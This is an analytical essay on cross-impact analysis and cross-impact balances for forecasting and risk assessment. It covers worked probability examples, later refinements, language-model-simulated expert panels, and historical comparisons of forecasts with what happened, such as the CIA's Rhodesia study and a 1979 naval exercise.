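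If the left side is negative, the lower limit is simply 0, and if the right side is above 1, the upper limit is 1. (Gordon prints the lower limit on its own with the inequality sign the wrong way round, but the sign is right in the combined formula that follows it.)

An expert who says that n could not happen if m did has therefore contradicted an earlier answer. The rule doesn't show which answer is wrong. The expert may have forgotten about m when estimating n, or the conditional estimate may have been too extreme. Gordon thinks working this out is one of the main benefits of the exercise, and it may well be, since the experts learn something even if nobody uses the final numbers.

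Conditional probabilities that pass this test can still contradict each other. In the matrix that Gordon uses to explain odds ratios, event 1 has a probability of 0.25 and event 2 has a probability of 0.40. The probability of event 1 rises to 0.60 if event 2 happens, and the probability of event 2 rises to 0.50 if event 1 happens. Both conditional probabilities are within their limits. But the first implies that both events happen with probability 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, and the second implies 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, so at most one can be right. If 0.60 is correct, the probability of event 2 must rise to 0.96 when event 1 happens.

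In the chemical example, growth in plastics raises the probability of government intervention from 0.20 to 0.30, while intervention lowers the probability of growth in plastics from 0.15 to 0.10. These figures make sense as claims about causes, since a boom in plastics alarms the public, the government responds, and its rules hold plastics back. But they can't both be true as conditional probabilities for the same period, because if one event is more likely given another, the second is also more likely given the first.

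So an expert's entry in the matrix may describe either how m would affect n or how much we should revise our estimate of n on learning that m happens at some point. Gordon's question about the "new" probability suggests the first meaning, but his limits are based on the second.

### Why pairs are not enough

With n events, the method needs n² − n conditional estimates, counting each direction of a pair separately, so 10 events need 90 estimates and 40 events need 1,560. At one minute each, 1,560 estimates would take 26 hours, and Gordon remarks that respondents may well fall asleep before they finish. He also notes that some uses of the method rely on people judging conditional probabilities better than ordinary ones, which was unproved. A later section covers how the results have compared with real events.

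Even a perfectly accurate matrix would miss some interactions, because it covers events only in pairs. Gordon acknowledges that important interactions may involve three or more events, and that collecting judgements about them would be far more work. Asking how each event depends on every pair of the others would take 360 questions for 10 events and 29,640 for 40. Two small examples show what the method misses without these questions.

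Suppose a type of fraud, C, happens if and only if voice-cloning software becomes widely available (A) and a bank starts to identify customers by their voices (B). A and B are independent, and each has a probability of 0.1, so C has a probability of 0.01. If A happens, C still requires B, so its probability rises to 0.1. The odds of C go from 1/99 to 1/9, an odds ratio of 11, and the ratio for B is the same.

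Now let both happen in a simulation, with C still undecided. The program multiplies the odds of C by 11 twice, which gives 121/99, or about 1.22. That is a probability of 0.55. The true probability is 1, because C always happens when A and B do. Every expert answered correctly, and the method still misses almost half the risk in the one case that an assessor of convergence cares about. (Multiplying the probability by ten twice would happen to give exactly 1 here, but that rule produces impossible results elsewhere.)

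The second example is worse for the method. Suppose a hospital and the local ambulance service each decide independently whether to switch to a new system for sharing patient records, and each has an even chance of switching. If exactly one of them switches, they can no longer exchange records. This failure, C, has a probability of 0.5. Learning only one of the decisions leaves that probability at 0.5, because C then depends on the other decision. A careful expert would therefore write 0.5 throughout the matrix, and every odds ratio would be 1. The method would show no link between the decisions and the failure, even though the two decisions together determine whether it happens.

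This second pattern may be rare in its pure form, but milder versions are easy to imagine wherever a harm comes from a mismatch between two choices rather than from either one alone. The first pattern is common. The software and robots in the laboratory are an example, since each is useless without the other.

### Turoff, Dalkey and SMIC

Other researchers soon proposed changes. In 1972, Murray Turoff published a version for events that can happen only once, such as a particular disaster, and so have no track record from which to calculate a probability. Turoff and Bañuls explain in *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis* that this version converts probabilities to a scale on which influences add up. The scale behaves like the logarithm of the odds, running from minus infinity to plus infinity, with 0 for a probability of 0.5. A probability of 0.25 becomes −1.10 and 0.60 becomes 0.41,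 so the other event in the earlier example adds about 1.5. Adding 1.5 to the logarithm is the same as multiplying the odds by 4.5, so adding influences in this way would also get both of the examples above wrong.

Turoff's more original idea was a term for the influence of everything not on the list. In a model of 18 events in software projects, Turoff and Bañuls calculated that unlisted events made up 9% of the total influence. Turoff supplied all the estimates himself, so the 9% can't reflect influences he hadn't thought of.

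In the master's thesis *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (1979), Schindler, a US Navy lieutenant, compared several versions of cross-impact analysis as aids to decision-making in an international crisis. Schindler classified Turoff's version as "assumed consistency" and chose a different one, by Mitchell and Tydeman, to try on an imaginary crisis in South Asia.

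Norman Dalkey's method starts with a matrix that obeys the laws of probability and calculates a possible set of probabilities for whole scenarios, meaning combinations of events that happen and don't happen. In SMIC, a French method from 1974, experts estimate one more probability for each pair of events, that of one event if the other does not happen. Gordon credits SMIC to Duperrin and Gabus, but Duperrin and Michel Godet wrote the paper that introduced it. One early study used it to examine the future of air traffic in Paris up to 1990.

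Both methods move attention from single events to scenarios. Simulation handles scenarios poorly, because one with a probability of one in a million turns up only about once in a million runs, and an analyst concerned with catastrophes may care about that one. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, had already proposed replacing the simulation with bounds on the probability that several events all happen or all fail to happen.

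### Treating every estimate as a constraint

A group at Aalto University in Finland has since rebuilt the method on this basis. *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2021) starts from the joint distribution, which lists the probability of every possible scenario. Three events that either happen or don't give eight scenarios, and their probabilities must add up to 1. Anything an expert says about one event or one pair is then a statement about sums of these eight numbers. For example, the probability that A and C both happen is the sum of the probabilities of two scenarios, one with B and one without.

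They also replace the odds ratio with a simpler multiplier, P(a|b) / P(a), which is how many times as likely a is once we know that b happens. The multiplier is the same in both directions. In Gordon's matrix, event 2 multiplies the probability of event 1 by 2.4, so event 1 must also multiply the probability of event 2 by 2.4, which again gives 0.96. Using one multiplier per pair rules out contradictions between the two directions and halves the number of estimates, to 45 for 10 events and 780 for 40. Gordon's upper limit becomes a cap on the multiplier, which can't exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two probabilities. For the events with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, the cap is 1.67, so the probability of the first can rise to 0.83 at most.

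However, the multiplier no longer describes causes. In the ambulance service, the dispatch system and telephones share a network, so each is 50 times as likely to fail when the other has failed. An assessor needs that multiplier to estimate how often both fail. But someone who put it into a policy test like Gordon's would wrongly conclude that a more reliable dispatch system makes the telephones more reliable, when only fixing the network would do that.

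Experts may give a probability as a range instead of a single number. Before each new question, a program can calculate which answers are compatible with the earlier ones, so contradictions never build up. When the experts have finished, the program finds the lowest and highest risk among all the joint distributions that fit their answers. The system is safe enough if the highest risk is tolerable, and unsafe if the lowest is not. If only the lowest is tolerable, the experts need to supply more information.

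This approach gives quite different results from Gordon's on the two earlier examples. In the fraud example, the experts' pairwise estimates are enough to determine the probability of C when A and B both happen. C has a probability of 0.01, and so do the combinations of A and C and of B and C, so C never happens without both A and B. Since A and B happen together exactly 1% of the time, C must happen every time they do. The program would therefore give a probability of 1, whereas multiplying the odds ratios gave 0.55 because it discarded some of the information in the estimates.

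If both the hospital and the ambulance service switch, the pairwise estimates are consistent with any probability of C from 0 to 1, so the program would report that whole range. This doesn't solve the problem, but it is far better than reporting a single figure of 0.5, because the width of the range shows the assessor that another question is needed.

Salo and colleagues tried the approach on a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. Nine factors, such as earthquakes, water flow and the speed at which barriers degrade, gave 1,152 scenarios. For each scenario, they had an estimate of the probability that people's radiation exposure would exceed a safety threshold. They then calculated the highest possible overall probability of exceeding the threshold as they added information.

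| Information included | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of each factor alone | 0.576 |
| Plus multipliers for factors known to be linked | 0.571 |
| Plus near-independence of the six factors that no other factor influences | 0.427 |

Knowing which factors were nearly unrelated helped much more than knowing how strongly the linked factors affected one another. The strength of the links hardly helped, even though a major earthquake made fast degradation of the barriers between 1.6 and 7 times as likely. The program searches for the worst case, which can combine many bad conditions unless someone rules that combination out. An assessor of convergence may therefore learn as much from asking which developments are unrelated as from asking which ones interact.

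The repository figures are illustrative. Salo and colleagues took the ranges from an earlier computer model instead of asking experts, and they warn that the numbers do not show whether the real site is safe. The exercise does support their case for counting every scenario. A method that keeps only a few plausible scenarios, as cross-impact balances (CIB) does, can understate the total risk because it leaves out the risk from the scenarios it drops.

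### When the experts contradict one another

Keeping every answer consistent takes patience and a lot of computing. In *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, Roponen and Salo (2023) therefore accept contradictory answers and look for the joint distribution closest to them. In their invented example about an island's electricity supply, reasonable-looking multipliers imply probabilities that add up to 1.014 instead of 1. Their program keeps the probability of each outcome exactly as the experts gave it, then chooses scenario probabilities that minimise the sum of squared differences between the experts' answers about each pair of outcomes and the values the distribution implies. It can also show which answers fit worst, so that the experts can reconsider them.

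The test case was how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. Military and research experts chose 11 factors, including printing costs, regulation and the use of printed spare parts. Each factor had three possible outcomes, which gives 177,147 scenarios. The experts rated how outcomes would affect each other's likelihood on a scale from −3 to 3, and Roponen and Salo converted the ratings to multipliers from one-third to three. Some ratings were mathematically impossible. In one set, stable growth in the industry made some levels of printing cost more likely and none less likely, even though the probabilities of all the levels must add up to 1.

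The program used these answers to calculate a 41% chance that 3D printing will not play a major role in supplying spare parts, either in peacetime or in a crisis. It also calculated that printed spare parts have practically no chance of becoming important if the forces have hardly any access to the digital files that printers need. Roponen and Salo conclude that the forces should start collecting the files early if they want the option of printing parts.

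The calculation took 3.9 seconds on a laptop, whereas fitting all scenarios at once ran out of memory at some tens of thousands of scenarios. The calculation is more efficient because it adds one factor at a time and lets experts specify that some factors are irrelevant to each other once the outcome of a third is known. On the fictional island, for example, nuclear power affects energy storage only through how much wind and solar power the island builds.

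Yet with 11 factors of three outcomes each, experts can give at most 242 independent facts about single factors and pairs, while the full distribution needs 177,146. Roponen and Salo set up the program to fill in the rest by staying close to an even spread of probability where the experts have said nothing. They consider this appropriate in the absence of other information, and it probably is for planning spare parts. An assessor looking for unexpected interactions has more reason to be wary, because the method will tend not to produce one that the experts' answers about pairs don't require.

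In their own test, they generated ten random distributions over eight factors, calculated the correct multipliers from each, and used the program to try to recover the original. The results matched the probabilities of every single factor and every pair exactly, but differed greatly from the originals because the information about larger groups had been lost. This was a deliberate worst case, as real developments are unlikely to depend on one another at random. But it confirms that the problem lies in the questions experts are asked, since no expert error was involved.

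Roponen and Salo point out that an analyst can easily add a constraint about three events, although collecting one for every group of three would be impractical. In the hospital example, one extra answer would be enough: the probability of failure is 0 if both organisations switch. But someone would have to think to ask, and a manager who has watched two organisations try to share records is more likely to do so than a forecaster filling in a matrix.

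## Cross-impact balances, the method without probabilities

An expert may be sure that cheap video analysis encourages a city to install more cameras, but not know by how many percentage points it raises the probability. Cross-impact balances (CIB) require only the direction and rough strength of each influence. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher in Stuttgart, developed the method in 2001, described it in detail in 2006 and worked out its mathematics in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009). CIB is typically used in energy, climate and sustainability research, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a web page of ZIRIUS, the University of Stuttgart research centre where the method is now based.

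An analyst first chooses the factors that matter, called descriptors, and gives each a few alternative states. Most energy studies use 10 to 20 descriptors with two to four states each. Experts then score how much each state of one descriptor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). They score only direct influences, because later steps account for the indirect ones.

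### Surveillance in an invented city

Suppose a city has three descriptors: video analysis (cheap or costly), cameras (dense or sparse) and legal limits on surveillance (strict or weak). Experts give these scores:

| If the city has | Effect on dense cameras | Effect on cheap analysis | Effect on strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap analysis | +2 | | +1 |
| Costly analysis | −1 | | 0 |
| Dense cameras | | +1 | −2 |
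| Sparse cameras | | −1 | +1 |
| Strict limits | −3 | 0 | |
| Weak limits | +1 | 0 | |

The alternative state gets the opposite score, so cheap analysis has an effect of +2 on dense cameras and −2 on sparse ones. Three descriptors with two states each give eight combinations. To test a combination, we add up the three rows for its states column by column, which gives an impact sum for every state. The combination is a consistent scenario if, for every descriptor, the chosen state's sum is at least as high as any other state's.

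Cheap analysis, dense cameras and weak limits pass the test:

- Cameras: cheap analysis gives dense cameras +2 and weak limits give them +1. Dense has a sum of +3 and sparse has −3, so dense fits.
- Analysis: dense cameras give cheap analysis +1 and weak limits give it 0. Cheap has +1 and costly has −1, so cheap fits.
- Legal limits: cheap analysis gives strict limits +1 and dense cameras give them −2. Strict has −1 and weak has +1, so weak fits.

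If we keep everything else and make the limits strict, the combination fails:

- Cameras: cheap analysis gives dense cameras +2 and strict limits give them −3. Dense has −1 and sparse has +1, so dense does not fit.
- Analysis: cheap still has +1 and costly −1, so cheap fits.
- Legal limits: the sums are the same as before, −1 for strict and +1 for weak, so strict does not fit.

A single misfit would have been enough to make the scenario inconsistent. The only other consistent scenario combines sparse cameras, costly analysis and strict limits. Its sums are −4 for dense cameras, −1 for cheap analysis and +1 for strict limits.

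Consistent scenarios can link descriptors that have no direct influence on each other. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people form opinions on a public question, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 combinations are consistent. Tom and Ray don't influence each other, yet they share an opinion in both, partly because Helen influences them both.

The scores have no unit. Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying every influence on one descriptor by the same positive number doesn't change the results, so a lawyer scoring the influences on legal limits and an engineer scoring those on cameras needn't agree on what a 3 means. But all the influences on a single descriptor must share a scale, because the method adds them up and a +2 cancels a −2.

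The result can depend on a single score. Suppose the experts decide that dense cameras have no effect on legal limits and change that −2 to 0. Strict limits then have a sum of +1 in the city with cheap analysis and dense cameras, so weak limits no longer fit. The only future left in the results is the one with sparse cameras.

### How the method handles feedback loops

CIB gives separate scores to the claim that growth in plastics encourages government intervention and the claim that intervention holds plastics back. Unlike Gordon's conditional probabilities, these scores don't contradict each other.

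In a loop like this one, though, none of the four combinations is consistent. If plastics boom, the government intervenes. Intervention ends the boom, the government then has no reason to intervene, and plastics boom again. An analyst can find such loops by succession: start from any combination, move each misfitting descriptor to its highest-scoring state, and repeat. Since there are finitely many combinations, this always ends in a consistent scenario or a repeating cycle.

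Self-reinforcing loops have the opposite effect. Dense cameras favour weak limits and weak limits favour dense cameras, while sparse cameras and strict limits also favour each other. This is largely why the invented city has two consistent scenarios.

Some cycles result only from the rule for changing descriptors. If every misfitting descriptor changes at once, the city with cheap analysis, sparse cameras and weak limits becomes one with costly analysis, dense cameras and strict limits, then changes back. In a real city, the price of software could change within months while a law took years, so the two would be unlikely to keep switching at the same time. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules, including one that changes only the worst misfit and one that changes the fastest-moving descriptor first. The consistent scenarios are the same under all four, but the cycles may differ.

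### What consistency says about likelihood

Nobody in a CIB study has to estimate how likely any state is, so the results don't show how likely a consistent scenario is. Consistency is closer to stability than to likelihood. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, which applies the method to crises that spread between global systems, describes CIB as a way to identify possible stable futures.

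An inconsistent scenario can still happen and last. A city that has already paid for its cameras may keep them long after a strict law passes. The scores show that something in that city is under pressure to change, but not how soon it will.

This is a serious problem for risk assessment because the transition may be the dangerous time. Suppose that in a given year there is a 70% chance that the city is in one of its two consistent scenarios, where the chance of serious misuse of footage is 1%. There is a 30% chance that it is somewhere in between, with cameras running under unsettled rules, where the chance of misuse is 10%. The overall risk is 0.7% + 3% = 3.7%, but an assessor who examined only the consistent scenarios would report 1%. Salo and colleagues warn about this kind of understatement.

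Some analysts try to get likelihoods out of CIB by counting how many starting combinations lead to each consistent scenario, a number known as its weight. In the invented city, the weights depend on the succession rule:

| Rule | Ends with cheap analysis, dense cameras, weak limits | Ends with costly analysis, sparse cameras, strict limits | Ends in a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every misfit changes at once | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
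| Only the worst misfit changes (both, if two tie) | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | None |
| Analysis changes first, then cameras, then law | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | None |

Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, proposes building a separate matrix for each period, choosing the scenario with the highest weight in each, and joining these into the "most probable" path. Zhao acknowledges that the weights change with the rule and suggests that policymakers choose the rule to suit their type of policy. But the weight counts all eight starting points as equally likely, though no expert has said they are, and the same scores lead three to six of them to the sparse-camera future, depending on the rule. I would read a weight as a description of the matrix, not as a probability, which would need evidence from outside it.

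### Whether CIB escapes the limits of pairs

Experts in a CIB analysis still judge influences between descriptors one pair at a time, so the fraud and hospital examples that Gordon's procedure got wrong are a fair test of CIB.

CIB can represent the fraud correctly, even though the fraud needs both voice-cloning software and a bank that identifies customers by voice. Weimer-Jehle shows how to score a result that needs two conditions: each condition contributes +1 when present and −2 when absent. The fraud happens when both are present, because the sum is +2, but not when only one is, because the sum is −1. However, the experts have to score absence more heavily than presence, and someone thinking about one pair at a time has little reason to do that. If they choose +1 and −1, the sum is 0 when only one condition holds, which is a tie, so CIB would accept both a city with the fraud and a city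 without it.

The hospital example is harder, because the failure happens if exactly one of the two organisations switches systems. No scores for the two decisions can reproduce this. The scores would have to sum to a positive number when only one organisation switches, and to a negative number when both or neither do. But the two positive sums together use the same four scores as the two negative sums together, so the totals would have to be equal, which is impossible because one is positive and the other negative.

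Adding a descriptor solves this problem. Weimer-Jehle proves that CIB can represent any system with a finite number of states if the analyst may add auxiliary descriptors. Here it is enough to add "both have switched", scored like the fraud. The failure then gets +1 from each organisation that switches, −1 from each that doesn't, −3 if both have switched and +1 otherwise. Its sum is −1 if neither switches, +1 if one does and −1 if both do, which is correct.

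So CIB is not limited to pairs in principle, but the analyst must already suspect that the combination matters before adding "both have switched". An analyst using Gordon's or Salo's method would need the same knowledge to ask a question about three events.

### What users report

Researchers who have built energy scenarios with CIB mostly praise it for being systematic. In the few comparisons with scenarios written through group discussion, some of them on climate, CIB tended to find futures that the groups had overlooked. It also records the scores behind each scenario, so a critic can find and dispute a specific judgment, which is much harder with a story that a workshop agreed on.

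The same users complain about the time the method takes. Fifteen descriptors with three states each require 1,890 scores, nine for each of the 210 ordered pairs of descriptors. Researchers therefore keep the list of descriptors short and merge factors. An assessment of convergence might then have a single descriptor called "AI", which would combine voice cloning with fraud detection and hide any interaction between them.

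Users also warn that the arithmetic can make opinions look more rigorous than they are. The score a group agrees on may be a majority vote or the view of its most powerful member. Some expert groups took to the method easily, while others were reluctant. Most of these reports come from people describing their own projects, and projects that went badly may never have been published.

### Experts simulated by a language model

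Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, tried to avoid the cost of human experts by simulating them. They had one language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five specialists on Germany's energy transition to 2050, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. They instructed the simulated specialists to argue and not to converge too quickly, but required them to agree on one answer to each question.

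The simulated panel chose 15 descriptors with three states each, filled in the matrix, and rated its confidence in every score from 1 to 5. A program then simulated 10,000 paths from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. It varied each score at random, by more when confidence was low, and added random shocks. Some descriptors, such as public acceptance, could also change by chance between periods.

The simulated paths shifted towards net-zero emissions by 2050. Ten simulated stakeholders, including industry, unions and environmental groups, then compared four paths and chose one that reached net zero with little use of hydrogen and with climate policy tightening only in 2045. That choice is weak evidence of what real stakeholders would prefer, because the simulated stakeholders' instructions favoured paths that reached net zero. Three more simulated experts turned the chosen path into numbers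 for energy models.

Ross and Ross do not report any comparison with human experts. Instead, they provide transcripts of more than 250,000 words that give the reasoning behind each decision. Readers can use these to find bad arguments, but could easily miss a wrong score that has a plausible argument. The panel's agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among five people. The five specialists share one model, as the ambulance service's dispatch system and telephones shared one network, so a gap in the model's training would affect all five at once. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts, which would help if the models didn't have the same gaps.

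A modest check would be to have human specialists fill in 100 of the 1,890 cells without seeing the model's answers. If they disagreed with the model no more than with one another, the case for simulated panels would be much stronger. The approach's speed is an advantage either way. Ross and Ross expect it to produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, so an assessor would have time to try several lists of descriptors.

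The panel also added a rule for one interaction among three descriptors, under which fast permitting strengthens the electricity grid more when public acceptance is high. Fifteen descriptors form 455 possible groups of three, so the panel, like a human one, had to notice which groups needed a rule.

### Scenarios exposed to shocks

Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, used the same AI-generated matrix to ask why simulated futures differ. A single band of outcomes on a chart can't show whether the spread comes from a sudden event, a different view of how the world works, or doubt about the scores. Ross therefore ran four types of simulation, with 500 runs for each line on the resulting charts:

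| Type | What the program varied |
|---|---|
| One-off shock | Random changes to the scores, 4.5 times as strong in 2030 |
| Different worlds | Three versions of the matrix, each with its own strength of shock |
| Uncertain scores | Every score redrawn in each period, with a spread that widened over time, plus shocks |
| Background shocks | Random shocks around one fixed matrix |

Few or no runs ended in high emissions in 2050, except in the type with uncertain scores, where 14 of 500 (2.8%) did. An assessor who trusted the panel's central scores would hardly have seen this outcome. But the 2.8% depends on how much uncertainty the program adds, and by 2050 it had multiplied the spread by six. A score with the lowest confidence then has a standard deviation of about 9 on a scale from −3 to +3, so most draws land at one end or the other. Ross says that the figure is not a validated probability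 and reports no full analysis of how the results change with such settings.

In the runs with a one-off shock, an average of 43% of periods ended in an inconsistent scenario. Standard CIB discards those scenarios, so this result is useful for assessors who worry about transitions. The figure is partly a product of the design, because the program changed one descriptor at a time and stopped after seven changes in each period, whether or not the system had settled. Ross set this limit because most periods would otherwise have ended in the same net-zero scenario.

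The three "worlds" are harder to interpret. Ross made them by scaling the scores in the original matrix, but he also changed the strength of the shocks, so a difference between two worlds can't be attributed to either change alone. The matrix came from the simulated panel, so there is also no human judgement to compare with the results.

Ross says it would be a misuse to present such simulations as a quantitative analysis of how a real system adjusts, because they apply structured expert judgement step by step through time. The shocks also act only on the 15 descriptors that the panel chose, so they can't show the effect of a technology the panel left out.

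## Cross-impact results compared with what happened

Several cross-impact forecasts are old enough to check against what happened. *Research on Cross-Impact Techniques with Applications to Selected Problems* (Gordon, Rochberg and Enzer, 1970) applied the method to questions in economics, political science and technology assessment. In 1994, Gordon cited studies of the nuclear industry, jobs and European carmakers that looked ahead to 2000, and a 1974 study of air traffic at the Paris airports up to 1990. The Paris forecast period had ended four years before he wrote, but he describes only the study's purpose.

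Published comparisons of cross-impact forecasts with actual outcomes seem to be very rare. The best-known early trials examined a past decision, concerned an imaginary crisis, or were published before the outcome was known. They still help to show where such forecasts are likely to go wrong.

### Four ways a forecast can fail

Suppose that in 2015 a panel used a list of ten events to forecast whether a city's police would be running live face recognition by 2025. The forecast could fail in four ways:

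- The list lacks a decisive event. Nobody on the panel thought of a pandemic, and for two years many people in the street wore masks.
- An event's own probability or date is wrong. The panel gave accurate software a 30% chance of being on sale by 2025, and shops had it by 2018.
- A link is wrong. The panel expected a strict privacy law to halve the chance that police would use the software. The law passed with an exemption for the police and made little difference.
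- The effect needs three or more factors. The police could do nothing without cameras, software and a database of photographs, and any two of these were useless. Experts who judged pairs of events would have seen only weak links.

Missing events and poor estimates need separate fixes. Better estimates can't make up for an event that nobody listed, and adding events to the list means many more links to estimate.

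It is also hard to tell from one outcome whether a forecast was wrong, because an event with a 20% chance should still happen one time in five. If a panel correctly gave 20% to each of 30 unrelated events, about six would happen on average, and 12 or more would happen only about 1% of the time. But researchers choose the events in a cross-impact study because they are related. In the extreme case, where all 30 depend on one cause and happen together or not at all, a panel whose 20% was exactly right would see all 30 happen 20% of the time and none happen 80% of the time.

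The links between events are even harder to check. Ten events have 90 links, each estimating how likely a second event is if a first one happens. We can check a link only if its first event happens. If three of the ten events happen, we get one observation for each of 27 links, and the other 63 remain untested.

A fairer test is whether the calculation improved on the estimates that went into it. In Gordon's invented example about the chemical industry, experts gave declining returns on research a probability of 0.20, and the simulation raised this to 0.29 if the government intervened more. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the government did intervene more. If returns then declined, the experts' estimate would score 0.64 and the simulation's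 0.50. If returns didn't decline, the scores would be 0.04 and 0.08. Average scores over enough events would show whether the simulation had improved the forecasts.

The same example shows how a single inconsistent date can make such a check impossible. One of Gordon's tables gives the events' probabilities by 2000, and the next gives the same probabilities by 1985. He took some of the text from older papers, so the earlier date probably came from one of those. The figures were only an illustration, but if a real study made this mistake, a checker wouldn't know whether to score a 15% chance by 1985 or a 15% chance by 2000.

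### The missile decision of 1968's first trial

Schindler describes how Gordon and Hayward tried their first computer program on the future of transport and on the past decision to deploy Minuteman, the nuclear missile that the United States began placing in underground silos in 1962. They gathered events from the literature, interviews and their own opinions, and made all the estimates themselves.

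They therefore knew how the missile events had turned out. That knowledge could have affected which events they listed, since they could see which ones had mattered, and every probability and link they estimated. Even an honest estimator finds it hard to forget an outcome. With ten events, there are ten probabilities and 90 links to choose, which makes 100 adjustable numbers to fit only ten known results. Very many different matrices would do that, so a perfect match with history would have been weak evidence that the method could forecast.

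A historical trial is also the weakest test of the failure that probably matters most in a real forecast, which is leaving out a decisive event. Someone working in 1968 was unlikely to omit a decisive event of the 1950s, but had no hindsight to help identify the decisive events still to come.

Even with hindsight, the estimators could not have fixed every problem, because the program's formula limited what they could express. Selwyn Enzer, who worked on later versions, pointed out that the strongest possible link could raise an event's probability from 20% only to 36%. An estimator who knew that one event had made another almost certain could not have entered a link that strong. Later versions used an odds scale, on which multiplying the odds by 20 raises 20% to 83%. The program also left every other probability unchanged when an event failed to happen, even if other events depended on it.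 Gordon and Hayward recognised this second problem and thought it would be easy to correct.

Their transport run was a real forecast. Fast underground trains gained more probability than any other future way to travel, which they thought might reflect changing customer preferences, social customs and new technology. Few such lines exist even now, although Japan is building one from Tokyo to Nagoya, mostly in tunnels. The forecast may still have been right, because an event whose probability rises from 10% to 30% remains unlikely.

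### The CIA and Rhodesia

In 1973 the US Central Intelligence Agency set up small staffs to try out methods from universities and industry. They first tested cross-impact analysis by trying to forecast events in Rhodesia, where a white minority government under Ian Smith was fighting two guerrilla movements. Heuer (1978), who ran the division responsible for this work, reported in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* that the technique was "very well received by the country analysts" and seemed promising for problems with complex interactions.

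The analysts' approval is evidence that they found the exercise useful, but it has little bearing on accuracy, since analysts can enjoy laying out assumptions that are wrong. Heuer presented the paper at a workshop in mid-1977, and the Rhodesian study became a chapter in Heuer (1979), *Quantitative Approaches to Political Intelligence*. Both came too early to compare the forecast with Rhodesia's independence as Zimbabwe in April 1980.

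The same office did test another method against events. It adapted a model of political violence and asked experts to update their estimates for Thailand, Argentina and Ethiopia every month for six months, to see whether the model could predict changes. Heuer called the results mixed and thought the model needed considerable work before anyone used it again. A similar record for Rhodesia would have been more useful than the analysts' approval, even with equally mixed results.

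Events in Rhodesia show how each kind of failure could have arisen. In April 1974 officers overthrew the government of Portugal, which ruled neighbouring Mozambique. Mozambique became independent the following year and let guerrillas operate along its very long border with Rhodesia. Analysts drawing up a list before the coup could easily have left it out. By 1977 US intelligence agencies were closely following the consequences, and the CIA's *Rhodesia-Looking Ahead* (1977) aimed to refine their forecasts of guerrilla strength and of the effect of economic pressure on Smith's government.

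In March 1978 Smith and three nationalist leaders agreed on a transition to majority rule, which the Heritage Foundation's *Rhodesia in Transition* (1978) described that August. The leaders of the two main guerrilla forces were not part of the agreement. One of the three nationalists, Bishop Abel Muzorewa, became prime minister in 1979, but foreign governments refused to recognise the new state and the war continued. Talks in London that included the guerrilla leaders produced a ceasefire that December. Robert Mugabe's party won the election in February 1980.

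Suppose the analysts had given the war a 30% chance of ending by 1980, and a 70% chance if Smith accepted majority rule. He accepted it and the war ended in time, so the 70% forecast would have scored well. But the agreement in which he accepted majority rule didn't end the war, so the analysts would probably have been wrong about the effect of his acceptance. Someone who checked only whether the war ended by 1980 would have missed this.

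The ceasefire also plausibly had several causes. It took an agreement that included the guerrillas, a British government willing to supervise the election, and neighbouring countries that wanted the fighting to stop. A matrix of pairs would have recorded each cause as a separate link, and none might have looked decisive.

### A calculation that went wrong

Schindler's 1979 trial at the US Naval Postgraduate School tested whether people's judgments about links between events were consistent. Nine naval officers and a civilian professor imagined a war spreading from Afghanistan into Iran and Pakistan over Baluchistan, a region the three countries share. They proposed 29 events that might follow and rated each for likelihood and importance. Schindler kept only six because he was doing the calculations by hand. He wanted three of them to be possible US responses, so he dropped some events, including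 a civil war in Iran, that the group had rated higher than two of those responses. The matrix could therefore have lacked a decisive event that the group had thought of.

Each respondent then answered 75 questions, five for each of the 15 pairs of events. Four asked how much more or less likely each event would become if the other had already happened or had failed to happen. The fifth asked which would probably come first if both happened within 14 days. Respondents complained that the task was monotonous and the wording convoluted.

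Schindler averaged the answers and calculated the probability of every possible sequence. For all 15 pairs he got impossible results, including negative probabilities and values above 30. He could not build any scenarios from them, and he suggested that people may not naturally think about events in terms of probabilities.

The averages that he printed do not support this. One pair consisted of Soviet-backed forces gaining control of Baluchistan and the Soviet navy building up its squadron in the Indian Ocean. The group's average answers were:

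- Control of Baluchistan had a probability of 0.60. This became 0.66 if the naval build-up had already happened and 0.56 if it had already failed to happen.
- The build-up had a probability of 0.80. This became 0.83 after control of Baluchistan and stayed at 0.80 without it.
- If both happened, there was a 23% chance that control of Baluchistan came first.

Solving the equations directly gives perfectly ordinary probabilities:

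| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both happen, build-up first | 38.0% |
| Both happen, control of Baluchistan first | 11.3% |
| Only the build-up happens | 30.7% |
| Only control of Baluchistan happens | 10.7% |
| Neither happens | 9.3% |

These add up to 100%. Control of Baluchistan happens in 38.0 + 11.3 + 10.7 = 60% of cases and the build-up in 80%. When both happen, control comes first in 11.3 out of 49.3 cases, or 23%. The other four answers also hold once we split the last three rows by which event was settled first. The same calculation gives valid probabilities for at least nine of the 15 pairs. So, at least for those pairs, the fault probably lay in the formulas Schindler used or in his hand arithmetic.

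When he ranked the eight impossible numbers for each pair, he found a regular pattern in seven of the 15 pairs, although chance would produce it in only about one pair in 100. He took this as a sign that the respondents had reasoned consistently after all. They apparently had, but the pattern is poor evidence of their consistency because it may come from the miscalculation of the numbers.

None of the four failures covers a mistake like this. It happened in an exercise with six events, where the averages and formulas were few enough to check by hand. In a study with 40 events, readers of the final probabilities would be unlikely to notice an error unless someone repeated the calculation.

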